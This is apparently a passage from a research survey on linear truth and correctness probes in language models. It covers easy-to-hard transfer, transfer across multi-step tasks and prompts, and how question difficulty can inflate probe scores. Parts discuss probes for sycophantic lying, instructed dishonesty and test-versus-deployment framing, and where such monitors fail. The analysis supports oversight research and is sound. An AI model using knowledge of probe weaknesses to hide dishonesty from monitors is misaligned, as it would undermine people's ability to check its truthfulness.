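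*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Farquhar and colleagues in which CCS made this kind of mistake, sorting statements by whether a character in the prompt agreed with them. Some of the quirky-model results fit this explanation. On inference between sentences, CCS trained on everything had a PGR of −0.04, almost exactly what a probe that imitated Bob would score. But Mallen and colleagues didn't test the cause directly, and hard examples may also weaken the signal CCS needs.

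In the replication by Paulo and colleagues, CCS again got much worse with more data, dropping from 0.71 to 0.54 in Mamba and from 0.70 to 0.54 in BTLM. CRC dropped by only 0.02 in each model, so its decline may not be general.

One advantage of CCS and CRC is that, when they were trained on easy, truthful examples, their scores on those examples predicted their scores on Bob's hard ones fairly well across layers and models. Logistic probes were less predictable, and some from later layers scored well on Alice's examples but reproduced Bob's errors.

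### What the quirky models leave open

The biggest limitation is that each model had been fine-tuned on the task that the probes later tested. That training included correct answers to hard examples, so it may have taught the model to represent easy and hard cases in the same way, while an ordinary model might represent them differently. The contrast-pair results have a further limitation because they use activations from the answer token, where the fine-tuning had not trained the model to do anything.

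"Hard" also has a narrow meaning in these datasets, usually a larger number or a less well-known book or city. City population didn't predict how well the models did. The PGR of 0.92 on hemispheres is therefore weak evidence of transfer to harder cases.

The arithmetic datasets do differ in difficulty, but hard sums may also require different steps from easy ones. In an easy sum such as 4,985 + 3 = 4,988, most digits of the answer match the larger operand, so comparing digits would catch many wrong answers. That shortcut fails for 4,985 + 1,362. Larger numbers also involve more carrying. Some of the probe's drop in performance on hard arithmetic could therefore come from the model doing a different computation.

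### Multiple-choice questions

Hase and colleagues used models that hadn't been fine-tuned to give wrong answers, and they included the hard-trained comparison. Their measure is:

Supervision Gap Recovered = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions. "Easy" and "Hard" refer to the training data, and "Unsupervised" is the model's accuracy when it answers without training examples. A value of 100% means that training on easy examples worked as well as training on hard ones.

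Their linear probe scores each possible answer and picks the one with the highest score. For each option, they ran the question and answer through Llama-2-70b and joined the final-token activations from the middle and last layers into a vector of 16,384 numbers. They trained on only 160 questions because the hardest set had 603 and they needed most of those for testing. The options for a question share its difficulty, so the probe can't choose between them by detecting that the question is hard.

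The probes improved accuracy modestly. When Hase and colleagues trained and tested them on questions of all difficulties, accuracy rose from 85.9% to 89.5% on school science questions, from 48.3% to 53.0% on high-school and college science questions, and from 62.4% to 68.8% on StrategyQA, a set of trivia questions that require combining facts.

They then asked which training data is better to collect if hard questions cost twice as much to label. For the same budget, probes trained on easy questions did better on hard ones more often than not. The easy-trained probes had twice as many examples, so this doesn't show that one easy question is as useful as one hard question. In a second experiment, they assumed that labellers make twice as many mistakes on hard questions. On the high-school and college set, easy data was the better choice once 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong.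 Those error rates are realistic for difficult subjects, so the result is a good practical argument for training on easy questions.

The paper's best-known result, that easy data recovers 70% to 100% of the gap, comes mainly from methods other than linear probes. Hase and colleagues say it holds for linear probes too, but when they compare methods, they single out only in-context learning (putting solved examples in the prompt) and QLoRA (a light form of fine-tuning) as consistently high. The share recovered would also be a noisy measure for probes. On the high-school and college set, the probe's overall gain was only 4.7 percentage points, so a 2-point error in the accuracy of the probe trained on easy data would change the share recovered by more than 40 percentage points.

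Even for in-context learning, some of the estimates are very uncertain:

| Test questions | Gap recovered on hard questions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| School science, by grade | 96% | ±10 points |
| College science | 97% | ±59 points |
| StrategyQA, by number of facts | 72% | ±93 points |
| Maths word problems, by number of steps | 79% | ±60 points |

Only the school science result is precise. The StrategyQA interval is wide enough to include zero benefit. Hase and colleagues also found that transfer weakened as the difference in difficulty between training and test examples grew. On college science questions, training on 8th-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap, and training on 3rd-grade examples recovered 57%.

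### Later challenges

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about fine-tuning. They measured difficulty using the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks, with a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one 2 points above it has an 88% chance. The researchers estimated both values from the results and split each benchmark into ten difficulty levels. They then fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Transfer was best between neighbouring levels and weakened as the gap between levels grew. When the gap was large, fine-tuning sometimes made a model worse.

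The two papers disagree partly because they rank questions differently. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty had little relation to their own measure on most benchmarks. The number of reasoning steps correlated with their measure at 0.49 on one set of maths problems and −0.08 on another. A split by school grade may therefore put many questions that are hard for models into the "easy" training set, which would make transfer look better than it is.

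These results may still understate how well probes generalize across difficulty levels. Fine-tuning changes the model and can damage abilities it already had, while training a probe leaves the model unchanged. Some levels were also very small, with about 117 questions each for school science. The experiment is worth repeating with probes, each trained at one of the ten levels and tested at all ten. MMLU-Pro, which has about 1,200 questions per level, is large enough for this.

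Canavan and colleagues raise a different concern, that hard examples may contain another feature more prominent in the activations than truth. They tested several methods, including a probe trained on easy number comparisons, on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

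Their easy set came from a different task, so these results don't isolate the effect of difficulty. But the same thing could happen within a task if, for example, users state their own opinions more often when they ask hard questions. A researcher can check by adding such an opinion to a random half of the hard test examples and comparing the probe's AUROC between the two halves.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed the maths solutions with political value judgements that have no agreed answer. A good probe would give these judgements middling scores, but the scores from every method that was unsupervised or trained on easy examples varied about as widely for them as for the maths. So an extreme score on a hard example is not good evidence that the model has worked out the answer.

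## Testing a probe on tasks that need more steps or other skills

Adding steps to a task changes the operations it requires as well as its difficulty. Checking where Paris is takes one retrieval, while checking how many of five cities are in Germany takes five retrievals, a count and a comparison. A truth direction learned from the first task may not capture what the model computes for the second, even if the model gets both right.

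### The transfer matrix

To compare tasks, a researcher trains one probe per task and tests each probe on every task. The scores form a transfer matrix, with a row for each training task and a column for each test task. The diagonal holds each probe's score on the task it was trained on, and the other cells show how well it transfers to other tasks.

As in the comparison of easy and hard examples, a transfer score means little without the in-task score from the same column. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on F3 (two-city lists) and tested it on F4 (five-city lists), where it had an AUROC of 0.57 at layer 25. F4's own probe scored 0.82, so the share of the above-chance signal that transferred is:

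(0.57 − 0.50) / (0.82 − 0.50) = 22%

If the score of 0.57 comes from F4's 600 test statements, its 95% interval is about ±0.046. The share could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 36%, and even at 36% most of the signal is lost.

This share, like the performance gap recovered in the quirky-model experiment, can be misleading when its denominator is small, so it's best to report both AUROCs alongside it. The share can also exceed 100% if the target's own probe is badly fitted.

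A probe trained on a hard task may do well on an easy one even if a probe trained on the easy task fails on the hard one. True and false statements of simple facts are so well separated in the activations that a rough direction can rank them correctly, while on a counting task even the best direction makes many errors.

### Adding steps to facts and arithmetic

At layer 25, probes trained on single city facts (F0) transferred well to negations (F1) and conjunctions (F2), but much less well to the counting tasks (F4 and F5). The paper excludes F3 from this drop when discussing Llama-3.1-8B, but its summaries across prompts and models group F3 with F4 and F5 as tasks with low transfer.

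In arithmetic, the A1 probe did well on other single operations, considerably worse on two operations, and even worse on three. Training on a harder task didn't solve the problem in either group. The F3 probe scored only 0.57 on F4, and the A2 probe scored below 0.65 on A3.

The counting result is better evidence that the direction changes, because F4's own probe found a better direction. A3 may have little linear signal at all. Suppose the A2 probe scored 0.64 on A3. If A3's own probe scored 0.65, 93% of the above-chance signal would have transferred, but if it scored 0.80, only 47% would have. The true and false A3 statements overlapped heavily in the layer-25 plots, so the A2 probe could score low on A3 mainly because even A3's own probe would.

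F4 also differs from F3 in two ways. Its lists are longer, and the model can no longer just check that both cities are in the country. Poulis and colleagues built lists of three and four cities, which could separate these changes, but used them only to measure in-task scores. A researcher could train a probe on three-city lists and test it on five-city lists, since both require counting. Good transfer would suggest that the F3 probe failed because counting is a different skill, while poor transfer would suggest that a longer count is enough to shift the direction.

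Changing the subject had surprisingly little effect on the A1 probe. Although it was trained only on equations such as "37 + 15 = 52", it had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the statements about cities in F0 to F2. The two kinds of statement must therefore share much of a truth direction at that layer. The A2 probe transferred only weakly to the same facts.

### Asking the model to judge the statement

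These experiments gave the model a statement with no instructions, and a model may not finish a calculation unless someone asks about the result. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. They tried other instructions too, including one that asked for "TRUE or FALSE".

The instruction changed the truth directions a good deal. For F0 to F2, the directions with and without it were almost at right angles, while directions learned under differently worded instructions were very similar. Probes trained on bare statements also lost accuracy on activations from prompts with the instruction. The loss was large for F3 to F5, smaller for arithmetic, and confined to certain layers for F0 and F1. A probe trained on bare statements may therefore need retraining before it is used in conversations where people ask the model to check a claim.

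Within a single prompt, instructions improved transfer from arithmetic to simple facts:

| Training task | Average AUROC on F0–F2, bare statements | Average AUROC on F0–F2, with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| A1: one operation | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| A2: two operations | Weak transfer | 0.96 |

The A3 probes followed the same pattern, except under "Is the following correct?", where the probe scored only 0.59 even on its own task. But transfer to the harder factual tasks stayed low under every prompt. Poulis and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between true and false activations on those tasks. Their explanation seems more convincing for arithmetic than for counting, since the F4 probe detected much more signal than the F3 probe in the same activations.

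Control prompts help show which part of the instruction mattered. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. When the prompt kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the directions stayed close to those for bare statements. Two other openings, "Read the following sentence." and the meaningless "Green table running bright.", also shifted the directions when followed by "Answer:", but by less, and the pattern of transfer stayed much the same as for bare statements. The improvement therefore seems to require both a request to judge the statement and a cue to answer. It also depends on the model. In the Gemma models, it appeared mainly in transfer from F3–F5 to F0–F2.

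Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured the same kind of dependence for a different concept, whether a prompt looks like a test of the model or like ordinary use. Noël placed identical task text inside 36 pairs of framings and computed a difference-in-means direction for each pair. Directions from the same framing, computed on separate halves of the items, had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different framings had a cosine of 0.37. Comparing halves of the data under one prompt can therefore make a direction look far more stable than it is.

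Noël's conclusions about model size also depended on the wording. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between the probe's score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.82 to +0.94 in three examples that differed only in framing. Truth probes may be less sensitive to wording, but anyone who claims they work better in larger models should check this under several prompts.

### Transfer to logic and question answering

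Bao and colleagues are more optimistic about transfer. They trained probes on plain and negated statements from six topics, such as animal classes and chemical symbols, and tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, every kind of probe scored above 0.5 on every topic, and scores were higher for "and" than for "or" on three of the six. Probes generally scored higher in more capable models.

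The paper counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation, which is a very low threshold for these tasks. On the balanced conjunctions that Marks and Tegmark built, a probe that detects the truth of only one half of each conjunction has an AUROC of 0.79. The probes were also never tested on unfamiliar facts, because the training statements covered every fact in the test statements.

There is also a logical reason conjunctions might be an easier test than counting. If the final activation encodes the truth of each half along the same direction, without combining them, a truth probe's score would rise with the number of true halves, so true conjunctions would score highest.

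| True halves | "A and B" | "A or B" | "Exactly one of A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false |
| 1 | false | true | true |
| 2 | true | true | false |

This score ranks every true "A and B" above every false one, and does the same for "A or B", so its AUROC is 1 on both. On "exactly one", it ranks true statements above the false ones where neither A nor B is true, and below the false ones where both are. If these two kinds of false statement are equally common, its AUROC is 0.5.

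F4 is also an "exactly" task, so an additional matching city can make a statement either true or false. This could explain why probes trained on single facts transfer to conjunctions but not to counts, though neither paper tests this. Adding "exactly one of these two statements is true" to the conjunction experiments would be a simple test, because the facts would stay the same and the length would barely change.

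Bao and colleagues then tested the same probes, trained on statements, on question answering. They took 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exam questions, and paired each question with one right and one wrong answer. For TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions, they sampled 20 answers per question from the model itself. The probes did better than chance on both, and generally improved when the prompt included solved examples, even if three of the five examples were wrong.

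On TriviaQA, about 55% of the sampled answers were correct. The probe accepted 80% of all the sampled answers, and 64% of those it accepted were correct, an improvement of about 9 percentage points. These figures imply that only about 20% of the rejected answers were correct, but also that the probe accepted about 65% of the wrong answers.

On MMLU, probes trained on simple statements generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself, so more than 100% of the in-task signal transferred, and the in-task probe is clearly a poor upper bound. Perhaps the model didn't know many of the answers, so the labels were often unrelated to what its activations encoded, while simple facts gave the probe cleaner training data. Because MMLU mixes many subjects, levels of difficulty and kinds of reasoning, success on it shows that truth directions can transfer from statements to exam questions, but not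 how many reasoning steps a task can involve before transfer fails.

### Why directions differ between datasets

The strongest evidence against a shared direction comes from probes of answer correctness. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven datasets to predict whether a model's own answers were right. The datasets cover general knowledge (Natural Questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD), biology (BioASQ) and mathematics (SVAMP and GSM8K). In Qwen 2.5 7B, probes transferred among the general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed elsewhere. Biology and mathematics were isolated from the rest.

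The cosine similarity between probe directions was below 0.5 for most pairs, but above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Probes with more similar directions transferred better (correlation 0.59). Cosines well below 0.5 can still be far higher than those of random directions, so "orthogonal" overstates how different the probes are.

Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use a penalty that sets many weights to zero. For most pairs of tasks, the two probes shared fewer than 15% of the numbers they used. This may understate how much the probes have in common. When several numbers carry the same information, a sparse probe may keep one and discard the others, so two probes could pick up the same signal through different numbers.

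Ordinary cosine similarity has a related problem. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 2) and (1, −2), but the second number in the activation never varies. Their cosine is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, which suggests strong disagreement, yet after centring they give every case the same score. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this with the Mahalanobis cosine:

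cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √((aᵀΣa)(bᵀΣb))

Here a and b are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. In the four-case example from the start, the two probes have an ordinary cosine of 0.71, but their scores correlate at only 0.45, a better match for their very different accuracies.

Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Some of the low cosines that Azizian and colleagues found may therefore come from noise in weights that hardly affect the scores. This noise doesn't explain their failures of transfer, which they measured directly with AUROC. The Mahalanobis cosine also doesn't help much on a task that nobody can label, because computing it requires a probe trained on that task.

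Ying and colleagues also found much better transfer than Azizian and colleagues did. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of five kinds of true and false statement (definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements) worked well on the other four. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to match a user's stated belief. They also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against the instruction. A probe trained on the dataset with this instruction scored 0.28 on the ordinary statements, well below chance.

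These failures occurred when the label depended on how the model was responding to someone, rather than on whether a plain statement was true. The tasks didn't require longer calculations. Chat training seems to contribute to the gap too. Probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds of statement scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version.

### Training on several tasks at once

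Training on varied data is the most obvious way to find a more general direction. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, first trained a logistic probe only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its accuracy was 82% on TruthfulQA and averaged 54% across eight other datasets. They then trained a probe on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested it on the same eight datasets, which belong to three kinds of task left out of training.

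| Training data for the logistic probe | Average accuracy on the eight test datasets |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% |
| 41 datasets from other kinds of task | 69.2% |
| The same, plus related datasets but not the target | 71.4% |
| All datasets, including the target | 79.1% |

The share of the signal that transferred rose from 15% to 66%, taking 50% as chance and 79.1% as the ceiling. The variety of the training data mattered much more than the number of examples, since 10 examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. The difference-in-means probe reached 70.5% accuracy on the unseen kinds of task, and 77.1% in Mistral 7B.

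Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4-turbo to write convincing wrong answers for many of the datasets, so some of this gain might come from probes learning to recognise its style. Style can't explain all of it, because the difference-in-means probe still averaged 68% on three test datasets of multiple-choice sentence completions that already included wrong answers. Liu and colleagues also trained their probes on the outputs of selected attention heads, which transferred better than the residual stream, so their results aren't directly comparable with those of Poulis and colleagues.

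Ying and colleagues found that a single probe trained on all their datasets, including sycophantic lying, did about as well on each as the best individual probe. They conclude that a general truth direction exists even where probes trained on one dataset fail to find it. But they tested the joint probe only on kinds of data it was trained on, and a probe can succeed under those conditions without any shared direction.

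Suppose a model encodes truth along a different axis for each of three tasks:

| Task | True activation | False activation | Score from the probe (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) | 1 for true, −1 for false |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | 1 for true, −1 for false |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −1) | 0 for both |

The truth directions for tasks A, B and C are at right angles to each other, yet a probe trained on A and B together is perfect on both. It does no better than chance on C. So a joint probe that works on all its training tasks could be using one shared direction or a sum of several separate ones. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be such sums. The transfer among their five kinds of statement is better evidence of something shared, because each probe was tested on a kind of statement left out of its training.

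Azizian and colleagues found signs of such a sum. Adding the weights of their seven single-task probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets, and both came close to each task's own probe. Performance dropped substantially when they left the target task out of training. Even the best weighted sum of the other six probes, chosen using labels from the target task, did worse than the target's own probe. A more flexible classifier, with 16 small neural networks and a component that chose between them, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

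The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Liu and colleagues trained on 41 datasets and recovered about two-thirds of the signal on unseen kinds of task. Azizian and colleagues trained on only six and fell well short of a probe trained on the target task itself. The greater variety of training data may explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that Liu and colleagues used answers supplied by a dataset or written by another model, while Azizian and colleagues used the model's own answers, in which the mistakes change from task to task.

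The benefit of varied training also seems to depend on the model. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), small probes trained on TruthfulQA alone scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on other datasets, although each of those datasets had its own usable signal. Joint training raised the average transfer score from 0.621 to 0.729 in Llama-3.2-1B, but only from 0.500 to 0.503 in GPT-2.

A transferred probe needs a threshold as well as a direction. Azizian and colleagues tried to make a probe accept fewer than 30% of the wrong answers on an unseen task. With the default threshold, it accepted 34% of them on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. Their most cautious method for setting the threshold reduced the average to 9%, but the probe then accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

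### Wording, format and subject

A new task usually comes with new wording, which alone can make it harder for a probe to separate true statements from false ones. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements by adding typos, negating them, translating them into French or Spanish, or putting them in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They measured how unusual each altered dataset was by its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns the text low probability.

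Linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements, but the score fell as perplexity rose. Nonlinear probes and the model's own true-or-false judgements also got worse. The decline was steepest on MMLU, and it persisted when Haller and colleagues kept only the MMLU questions the model had answered correctly in their original form.

Haller and colleagues retrained their probes on each altered dataset, so these scores measure performance within a task, not transfer between tasks. They show that probes can recover less information about truth from the activations when the text is unusual. Some of that loss is expected, because a typo in a city's name can hide which city it is, and machine translation can introduce errors.

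The finding still matters for complexity, because statements with more steps may also be less like ordinary text. A model's training data probably contains "The city of Paris is in France" many times in some form, but hardly ever a sentence that counts German and Greek cities in a list of six. A researcher could measure each statement's perplexity and compare F0 with F4 on subsets with similar perplexity. They could also reword the F0 statements until they are as improbable as those in F4. If the F0 probe's AUROC then fell to about 0.8, the odd phrasing would be enough to explain the in-task drop.

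Subject seems to affect probes less than format does, at least in two narrow comparisons. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes on medical questions, changing one thing at a time. Switching to another exam collection hurt the probes more than switching to another specialty or style of language. In *Rift* (2026), probes that separated honest from lying responses transferred perfectly between geography, science and history when the format stayed the same. That study used only 12 facts per subject and a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so it shows little more than that a probe can work on a new subject.

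### What separates the results

The experiments disagree partly because they change different things between training and testing.

| Work | What the label records | What changes | Largest model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poulis and colleagues | Statement truth | Number and kind of steps, prompt | 9B | Good transfer to negation and conjunction, poor transfer to counting |
| Bao and colleagues | Statement truth, then truth of answers | Logic, format, subject | 70B for logic, 8B for questions | Above chance on "and", "or" and questions in an 8B model, but above chance on negation for all six topics only in the instruction-tuned 70B model |
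| Azizian and colleagues | Answer correctness | Dataset, subject, skill | 8B | Good among general-knowledge sets, poor elsewhere |
| Liu and colleagues | Truth of supplied answers | Kind of task | 13B | About 54% accuracy from one dataset, 70% from 41 |
| Ying and colleagues | Statement truth and honesty | Kind of truth, kind of lie | 70B | Good across five kinds of truth, poor on sycophantic lying |
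| Haller and colleagues | Statement truth | Wording, with the probe retrained | 70B | Signal weakens as text becomes less probable |

Only Poulis and colleagues add steps while keeping the underlying facts the same, so their results are the most direct evidence about complexity. The other experiments show that a probe can fail for reasons unrelated to the number of steps, and can succeed across quite different subjects if the statements are simple.

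Transfer could still depend on model size. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements, and in stronger models these probes transferred to negated statements on more topics. Poulis and colleagues found poor transfer to the harder factual tasks in all four of their models, but the largest had only 9 billion parameters. None of the studies in this group tested transfer from simple facts to counting in a 70B model, where it might well be better.

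Poulis and colleagues tried training on a harder source task and instructing the model to judge the statement, but neither remedy restored transfer to tasks with more steps. Training on many datasets looks more promising, but Liu and colleagues tested it on different kinds of tasks that weren't graded by number of steps. They trained on data that included arithmetic and multi-step questions, and tested on sentence completion, short factual answers and summaries. Azizian and colleagues tried combined and flexible probes, likewise on different tasks that weren't graded by steps.

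A direct test would be to train one probe on a mixture of F0 to F3, A1 and A2, and test it on F4, F5 and A3. The mixture should contain 1,400 statements, the same number as F4's own training set, so that extra data can't explain any improvement. A second probe should be trained on a mixture of the same size, with three-city lists replacing some of the statements. If the first probe scored well above 0.57 on F4, variety alone would have helped. If only the second did, the probe would need examples of counting before it could work on longer counts, and a researcher would have to label some statements for every new skill.

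## Checking whether a correctness probe reads difficulty

Models fail more often on hard questions, so a probe that predicts whether a model's own answer is right can score well by recognising which questions are hard, without detecting anything about the answer.

Suppose a model answers 95% of one-operation arithmetic problems correctly and 50% of three-operation ones, and a researcher tests a probe on equal numbers of each. A probe that detected only the number of operations would have an AUROC of 0.78. But within either group, it would do no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

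A researcher who writes statements can keep difficulty from predicting truth by including equal numbers of true and false statements at each level of difficulty. But whether a model's own answer is correct depends partly on the problem's difficulty. Discarding answers until each level has equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones only controls for difficulty as the researcher measures it. If the measure is the number of operations, for example, 20 × 5 × 2 and 83 × 67 × 49 are at the same level, even though the first is much easier.

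### Difficulty in the activations

The confound matters more because difficulty is easy to recover from activations. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models to predict difficulty ratings from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the ratings of AMC problems (from American school maths competitions) and 0.81 with those of Codeforces programming problems. Both sets of ratings are based on how well people did on the problems.

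On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems rated for difficulty by how well language models did on them, the best correlation was only 0.58. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode difficulty for humans better than difficulty for other models. But the human and model ratings cover different problems, and GSM8K may have a narrower range of difficulty, which would lower the correlation whether the ratings came from humans or models.

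Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, found much the same with linear regression on DeepMath, a set of harder maths problems with difficulty ratings. The average prediction was 2.7 for problems rated 3 and 9.6 for problems rated 9. The models they tested also got fewer problems right as the ratings rose, so a probe could predict correctness from the direction the regression found.

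The most useful predictor of correctness is a question's difficulty for the particular model, which human ratings only approximate. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, counted a question as easy if the model got it right in all three attempts. Using the activation from the question alone, their two-layer neural network separated easy questions from hard ones with an AUROC as high as 0.94. A linear probe, being simpler, might do less well.

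### Two kinds of pairs

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives an identity for how much difficulty can contribute to a probe's score. AUROC is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the probe scores the correct answer higher, with ties counted as half. If the model has attempted each question several times, the two answers in a pair can come from the same question or from different questions.

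Suppose there are N pairs, of which N_w come from the same question and N_b from different questions. Let r_w and r_b be the numbers of pairs of each kind that the probe ranks correctly. Then:

(r_w + r_b)/N = (N_w/N) × (r_w/N_w) + (N_b/N) × (r_b/N_b)

Writing λ for N_w/N, the share of pairs that come from the same question, this becomes:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC

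A score that depends only on the question is the same for every attempt at that question. All pairs of attempts at the same question are therefore tied, so the score's within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5.

Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly in nine of ten attempts and a hard question correctly in one of ten. A probe gives every attempt at the easy question a high score and every attempt at the hard one a low score.

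| Correct answer from | Incorrect answer from | Pairs | Share ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 × 1 = 9 | 0.5 |
| Hard question | Hard question | 1 × 9 = 9 | 0.5 |
| Easy question | Hard question | 9 × 9 = 81 | 1 |
| Hard question | Easy question | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

Of the 100 pairs, 18 contain two answers to the same question, so λ is 0.18. The between-question AUROC is 81/82, or 0.988, and the pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. The probe can't tell a right answer from a wrong one on either question, but a researcher who looked only at the pooled figure would think it was excellent.

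A second probe might rank every right answer above every wrong answer to the same question, but have an overall score level that shifts at random from one question to the next. Its average pooled AUROC would be 0.18 × 1 + 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.59. The first probe would have a much higher pooled score, even though only the second detects errors.

Adding questions makes this worse. With 50 easy and 50 hard questions of the same kind, only 900 of the 250,000 pairs come from the same question, so λ is 0.0036 and within-question ranking has almost no effect on the pooled AUROC. With one attempt per question, which is the standard design, λ is zero, so even a perfect pooled AUROC cannot show that the probe detects anything about the attempt itself.

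Pooled scores can also mislead a researcher who compares tasks with different numbers of steps. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly in one task, while in another it has a 90% chance on half the questions and a 10% chance on the rest. Its accuracy is 50% on both, but a score based only on difficulty has an AUROC of 0.50 on the first and 0.90 on the second. A correctness probe's AUROC could therefore rise or fall between tasks just because one contains a wider range of difficulty.

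### Early signals on maths problems

To test how well difficulty alone predicts correctness, Bulut scored each answer by the share of the model's other answers to the same question that were correct. This score doesn't use the question's wording or anything in the answer. On 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 maths problems, it had an AUROC of 0.873, although for 92% of the problems it relied on only one other answer. On 64 graduate-level science questions, with 256 answers each from Llama-3.3-70B, it reached 0.917. Published probes of reasoning outcomes mostly score between 0.79 and 0.95, so difficulty alone could account for many of those results.

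This method slightly understates the value of recognising the question. In the ten-attempt example, each right answer to the easy question has eight right answers among the other nine, while the wrong answer has nine. The score therefore ranks the wrong answer above the right one in every same-question pair, which lowers the pooled AUROC from 0.90 to 0.81.

Bulut then tested whether the start of an attempt adds anything to a question-only baseline, a predictor that uses no part of the attempt. The experiment used 89 maths problems and two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. Bulut fixed the analysis before looking at the 17 test problems. The baseline used each problem's human difficulty rating, topic and simple text statistics, along with the model's identity, and had an AUROC of 0.83.

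Adding 15 summary statistics from the model's first 512 tokens raised the AUROC to 0.85. These included the model's average uncertainty and how much its activations changed from token to token. The 95% interval for the gain was −0.054 to +0.167, so this test can't rule out a substantial benefit. It's also a weak test of linear probes, because a few summary statistics may discard information a trained probe would have used.

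Bulut found stronger evidence by reconstructing a published result. Joey David had reported an AUROC of 0.84 for a probe on the first four tokens of a model's reasoning, using one attempt per problem. Bulut repeated this with a public dataset of 128 maths problems, each with 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and got a pooled AUROC of 0.849. Bulut then used the same probe to rank right and wrong attempts at the same problem, for the 22 problems that had enough of both.

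| Tokens into the attempt | Pooled AUROC | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

At four tokens, the 95% interval for the within-question score was 0.466 to 0.527. The probe's success on the pooled data therefore came almost entirely from distinguishing between problems. Bulut suggests that the earliest activations still contain information about the question, which fades as the model writes. This would explain the rapid fall in the pooled score.

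A chance score at four tokens isn't surprising, since attempts at the same problem have barely begun to differ. The result at 512 tokens is more informative, but the dataset allowed up to about 32,000 tokens per attempt, so many attempts may still have been far from an answer. A probe applied to completed answers could be much better at separating correct from incorrect attempts at the same question.

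The pooled training data might also have led the probe to learn difficulty and miss a weaker signal about the attempt. Bulut checked this by subtracting each problem's average activation and training new probes on what remained. The new probes' within-question AUROC was 0.490 at four tokens and 0.556 at 32 tokens (interval 0.522 to 0.588), then stayed between 0.52 and 0.54. The activations therefore contain some information about the attempt, but on average it's very weak.

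Training a separate probe on each problem showed that the signal was concentrated in three of the 22 problems, where the probes scored between 0.78 and 0.92 at four tokens. These problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 wrong attempts. In two of the three, wrong attempts were four to six times shorter than right ones, apparently because the model sometimes answered without reasoning first.

### A signal within questions on a logic task

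Kirin found a clearer within-question signal in Ouro-RLTT, the looped model discussed earlier. Each question in the main task gives some facts and if-then rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The model attempted each question four times. The probe used activations averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin excluded attempts in which the model had already stated an answer by then.

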